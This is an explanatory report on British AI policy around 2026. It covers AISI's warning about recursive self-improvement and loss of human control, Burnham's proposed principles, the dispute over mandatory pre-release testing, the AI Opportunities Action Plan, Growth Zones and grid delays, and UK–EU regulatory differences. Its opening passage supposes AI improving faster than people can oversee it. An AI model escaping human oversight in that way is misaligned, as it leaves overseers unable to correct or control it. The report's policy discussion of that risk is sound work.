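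In the first passage, the directors said they saw evidence that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development, but they were highly uncertain how far this would go. It might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. In the second passage, they warned that AI may improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it unless something changes, though they remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

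The warning differs greatly from the renamed institute's early emphasis on fraud and weapons, and suggests that the institute kept working on the risk of losing control of AI after its name changed. It also suited the government's plans, since Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter on the day he launched an international initiative, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). His request helps to explain the timing, though it doesn't make the directors' judgement less sincere.

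Burnham wants other countries to agree to four principles:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He said the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. He left independent evaluation up to companies, offering AISI's help to those that wanted it.

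### Should testing be a legal duty?

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty on developers to submit models for independent testing before release. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated, and that no country could pass such a law alone. According to Constantin, the Guardian reported that officials also feared AISI could lose its early access to American systems if the government created a new regulator. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) quoted Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

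Some evidence supports his concern. Apple and Meta both held AI products back from the European Union in 2024 and blamed its rules, although Apple later released most of its features there. Britain is a smaller market, so it would be more likely to lose a product than to change how an American company works. Voluntary testing also lets developers share sensitive information with AISI without worrying that it will become evidence against them.

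The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A duty tied to sales would not require Britain to regulate laboratories in California. A company that refused would have to give up British customers, whereas at present it can refuse without legal consequences. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has also called for testing before release to become the norm, though an international agreement could bring that about instead of a British law.

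Another problem with relying on goodwill is that when disclosure is voluntary, the developer decides what the public sees, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a redaction is justified. In the exchange with Burnham, Byrne said Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The company may have had sound security reasons for doing so.

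In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan argued that expert institutions matter as much as legislation. He said early laws against child labour in mills achieved little until the government created a factory inspectorate in 1833. His argument is fair when applied to AISI's scientists, but the comparison also supports his critics, because the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills.

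The September dispute over access weakens both the case for voluntary cooperation and the case for a law. Voluntary cooperation failed as soon as Washington objected, but a British law might have failed too, by forcing the companies to choose between the two governments. Its value would depend on whether they cared more about selling in Britain than about staying on good terms with the White House. Reynolds evidently thinks they would not, though Britain has not tested this.

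Ministers may still acquire some powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) wrote in October, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the government had proposed a new clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention such a power when it summarised the bill on 30 November. If Smith's reading is right, the government could demand a test when it saw a reason to, but developers would not necessarily have to submit every new model before release, a step Labour's original plan required.

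## The AI growth plan and the UK's divergence from EU rules

While the frontier AI bill was delayed, ministers pressed ahead with a plan for building and using more AI. Peter Kyle commissioned it from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, and the government published it on 13 January 2025 as DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Clifford made 50 recommendations. Some cover computing power, data and skilled staff. Others are about getting public services and businesses to use AI, or backing British companies at the frontier so that the country becomes "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

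Clifford called the plan an asymmetric bet. If AI progress slows, Britain can still use the computers and the trained staff. If progress continues, a country without them may have to leave the important decisions to others. The argument is weaker for data centres than for training people, because data centres use land and electricity that others want.

### Two computing targets

Clifford's target in the plan was to expand the capacity of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and start-ups, at least twentyfold by 2030. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) put this at 420 AI exaFLOPS, up from 21 in 2025, at a cost of more than £1 billion. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Clifford expected the cost to rise by much less than twentyfold, because chips keep improving.

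The roadmap added a target for data centres in general, most of which are private. RCR Wireless' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030* put it at 6 gigawatts or more, three times the estimated capacity at the time. The target is for the electricity that data centres can draw, so Britain could hit one target and miss the other.

### How an AI Growth Zone is meant to work

An AI Growth Zone is an area where the government eases planning and power supply for AI data centres. DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (November 2025) called slow grid connections "the single biggest blocker".

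A developer normally joins a queue for a grid connection, often behind speculative projects that may never need one. Under DSIT's plan, a developer in a zone would get priority when another project dropped out, and network operators could reserve capacity for it at a particular connection point. Ministers were also exploring whether developers could build their own high-voltage lines and substations. DSIT thought the whole package could cut the wait for power by up to five years.

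The zones are also meant to make electricity cheaper in places where the grid has too much of it. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more than the lines to the south can carry, and managing the surplus costs money. A data centre in Scotland could use that power. DSIT planned to pass on the saving from April 2027 as a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. A 500-megawatt data centre could save up to £80 million a year, which at the Scottish rate assumes that it runs at about three-quarters of full power.

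Councils would still decide most planning applications, with help from a £4.5 million national team of specialists. Ministers could take over an application and decide it themselves. English councils would have a financial reason to approve applications, because they would keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years, worth perhaps £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site.

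### What the government had delivered

The government said in January 2026 that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) listed five zones, including two in Wales and one in Scotland, and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Companies must have only promised much of this, because the document described taking the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do.

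Progress on public computing also looks smaller than DSIT suggested. The department cited the launch of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, as evidence that it was meeting the twentyfold target. But Isambard-AI supplies nearly all of the target's 21 exaFLOPS baseline, so the increase has to come from later machines, beginning with a sixfold expansion at Cambridge that was due by spring 2026.

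The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded the overall result "a solid C" and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Feng Li of Bayes Business School objected to this measure of success, writing in *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that Britain would lead the world "if success were measured by activity".

The government has not kept a promise that bears directly on AI safety. In DSIT's official response to the plan (2025), it said it would consult on the frontier AI bill and intended to give AISI a statutory basis. In *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (February 2026), Lord Holmes, a peer who has introduced his own AI bill, complained that ministers had not even produced a consultation.

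The data centre target looks difficult too. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, judged in July 2025 that Britain was unlikely to reach 6 gigawatts by 2030 at the current pace of construction. Tripling capacity means adding about 4 gigawatts. The government expected each zone to provide at least 500 megawatts, and one of them more than a gigawatt. At those minimums, five zones would add about 3 gigawatts, even if developers finished all of them on time.

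### Planning, power and politics

*Planning, power and politics threaten Britain's AI dreams*, a November 2025 article by Bristow, Earl and Bambridge, lists three obstacles in its title. Public evidence from other sources supports all three, though not equally.

Ministers can overrule a council's planning decision, but this doesn't always save time. In July 2025 Angela Rayner, then housing secretary, approved a data centre near Iver in Buckinghamshire that the council had refused. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, challenged the approval in court. In January 2026 the government conceded that it should not stand, because of a mistake over whether the project needed a full environmental assessment. The Growth Zone policy relies partly on the same power to take over decisions, and courts can still overturn badly reasoned decisions made under it.

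In response, the government plans to change the policy that decision-makers apply. DSIT said in November 2025 that it would consult on giving Growth Zones "significant weight" in planning decisions. It was also considering cutting the approval time for the very largest projects from 18 months to 12.

The clearest case of a power shortage delaying a project is in Loughton, Essex, which was not among the five zones. The British company Nscale planned to open what it called the country's largest AI supercomputer there in early 2027, with 50 megawatts of computing and room to expand to 90. If the site drew 90 megawatts continuously, it would use about as much electricity as 315,000 homes, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* that the project faced years of delay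 because the grid could not supply enough power in time.

Microsoft, which was to be the main customer, then pulled out, according to *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026). Microsoft said the decision concerned a single site. Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it was looking for other sources of power. The grid may not have been the only problem. The site was still a scaffolding yard in March 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (InternetUA, 2026), so an opening in early 2027 already looked doubtful.

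InternetUA also cited figures from the energy regulator, Ofgem, showing that 315 data centres were waiting for grid connections in June 2026, with requests totalling 73 gigawatts. That is far above Britain's peak demand of roughly 45 gigawatts and about 12 times the government's 2030 target. Developers will probably never build most of these projects, but the requests can still delay the serious ones. Developers of about 100 data centres were planning their own gas-fired power stations, which would avoid the queue but make it harder for Britain to meet its climate targets.

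The price of electricity is a separate problem, because British industry pays more than its competitors in most of Europe and far more than those in the United States. The planned discounts would help in Scotland and northern England, but they don't cover the Welsh zones or Culham in Oxfordshire, which the government chose as its first zone. The Loughton case offers little evidence about price, because the companies blamed the delay.

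Opponents of new data centres have not changed national policy. Stan (2026) reported in *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* that Burnham refused to back a pause on building them. The article also covered a report by the group Verdant, which expected data centres to create only a quarter of the jobs projected by techUK, the industry's trade body. Both figures are forecasts by groups with a side in the argument. The dispute matters locally because jobs are one of the main benefits ministers offer to people who will live near the data centres.

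The government has tried to answer those residents. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published on 28 October, covers lower electricity bills, investment in local communities, environmental standards, jobs and national security. Ministers did not slow down, however, and in November the growth minister called data centres "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

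Power has the strongest evidence of the three obstacles, and the government agrees. Ministers can change planning policy within months, but new power lines and substations take years.

### Releasing one model in two markets

Clifford called Britain's light regulation a strength compared with "other more regulated jurisdictions". The obvious comparison is with the European Union, whose AI Act became law in 2024. The difference between UK and EU rules is clearest for a developer releasing the same frontier model in London and Paris in December 2026.

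The Act covers what it calls general-purpose AI models, which are much the same as foundation models. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Frontier models passed that mark years ago. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

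| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the authorities | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | No duty |
| Testing | The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce serious risks | No specific duty; AISI tests by agreement |
| Documents | Technical records, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | No equivalent duty |
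| Serious incidents | Report to the Commission without undue delay | No general duty |
| Dangerous models | The Commission can evaluate a model and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it | No general power |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specific to models |

In Britain, the developer must still comply with data protection, consumer and equality law, and the Online Safety Act covers some chatbots. These laws deal with particular harms, such as misuse of personal data, and none of them addresses whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

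Neither market requires official approval before release. In the EU, the developer does its own testing, and the Commission can step in afterwards. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also promise to send the Commission a safety report around the time of release. Meta refused to sign and has to show that it complies in another way.

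AISI's pre-deployment testing may therefore give Britain an earlier and closer look at models than the EU gets. The EU has the advantage when a developer refuses to cooperate, because the Commission can demand information and impose a fine, while AISI can only repeat its request.

Britain's copyright rules on AI training are stricter than the EU's. EU law lets companies copy material for commercial AI training unless the owner has opted out, while the British exception covers only non-commercial research. Clifford recommended rules "at least as competitive as the EU", which would have brought the two closer together. Ministers consulted on an opt-out system but abandoned it after protests from the creative industries.

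### Digital competition

The EU also relies more on fixed rules in digital competition. Its Digital Markets Act imposes standard obligations on "gatekeepers" and presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU for a service such as a search engine or an app store.

The EU's approach is quicker to apply and easier to predict than the CMA's company-by-company rules, but a rule written for app stores may work badly for an AI assistant. The CMA can fit the rule to the problem, but it must investigate a company before designating it and do more work before imposing a requirement. The maximum fine is the same in both systems, except that the EU can double it for repeat offences. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025.

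The EU's list of covered services has no separate category for AI models. Both regimes therefore apply to AI mainly through the search engines, operating systems and other products that deliver it.

### Does divergence bring investment?

In July 2025, Peter Mandelson, then Britain's ambassador in Washington, said the UK was "benefiting from not being bound by European Union regulation" (Bloomberg Government, *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says*, 2025). Mandelson was trying to win over American companies at the time, so his remark is better evidence of the government's sales pitch than of what investors wanted.

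Britain consistently ranked third in the world for private AI funding between 2013 and 2024, behind the United States and China. Lighter AI rules than the EU's cannot explain that ranking, because Britain was an EU member for more than half of that period and the AI Act's duties on model developers began only after 2024.

France is a useful comparison because it is bound by the AI Act. At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI. Like the British totals, this figure was a total of pledges. It still suggests that investors will accept EU rules if a country has other attractions, such as France's plentiful nuclear power. Britain lost Microsoft as a customer at Loughton over electricity, a problem that lighter AI regulation could not solve.

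The case for diverging from EU rules is stronger for AI products than for data centres. Apple and Meta held some AI features back from the EU, and British users and businesses may gain if they get new tools sooner. A data centre in Essex can serve customers abroad, so its owner has less reason to care about the rules for releasing a model in Britain.

Critics of divergence argue that British companies have to follow EU rules anyway. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Lighter rules at home therefore make little difference to a British developer with customers in Germany. If Britain later wrote different rules, the developer would have to follow both sets.

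That argument is legally sound, but it applies to fewer British companies than it seems to. Britain had 5,862 AI companies in 2024, and 95% were small or medium-sized. Hardly any train a model large enough to trigger the Act's strictest duties. The main exception is Google DeepMind in London, whose parent company sells its models throughout the EU.

Most of the others build products on someone else's model, and their duties depend on what the product does. For example, the Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, while the maker of a simple customer service chatbot mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. A recruitment company that sells only in Britain avoids the EU's requirements, but it would have to meet them to sell in an EU country such as Ireland.
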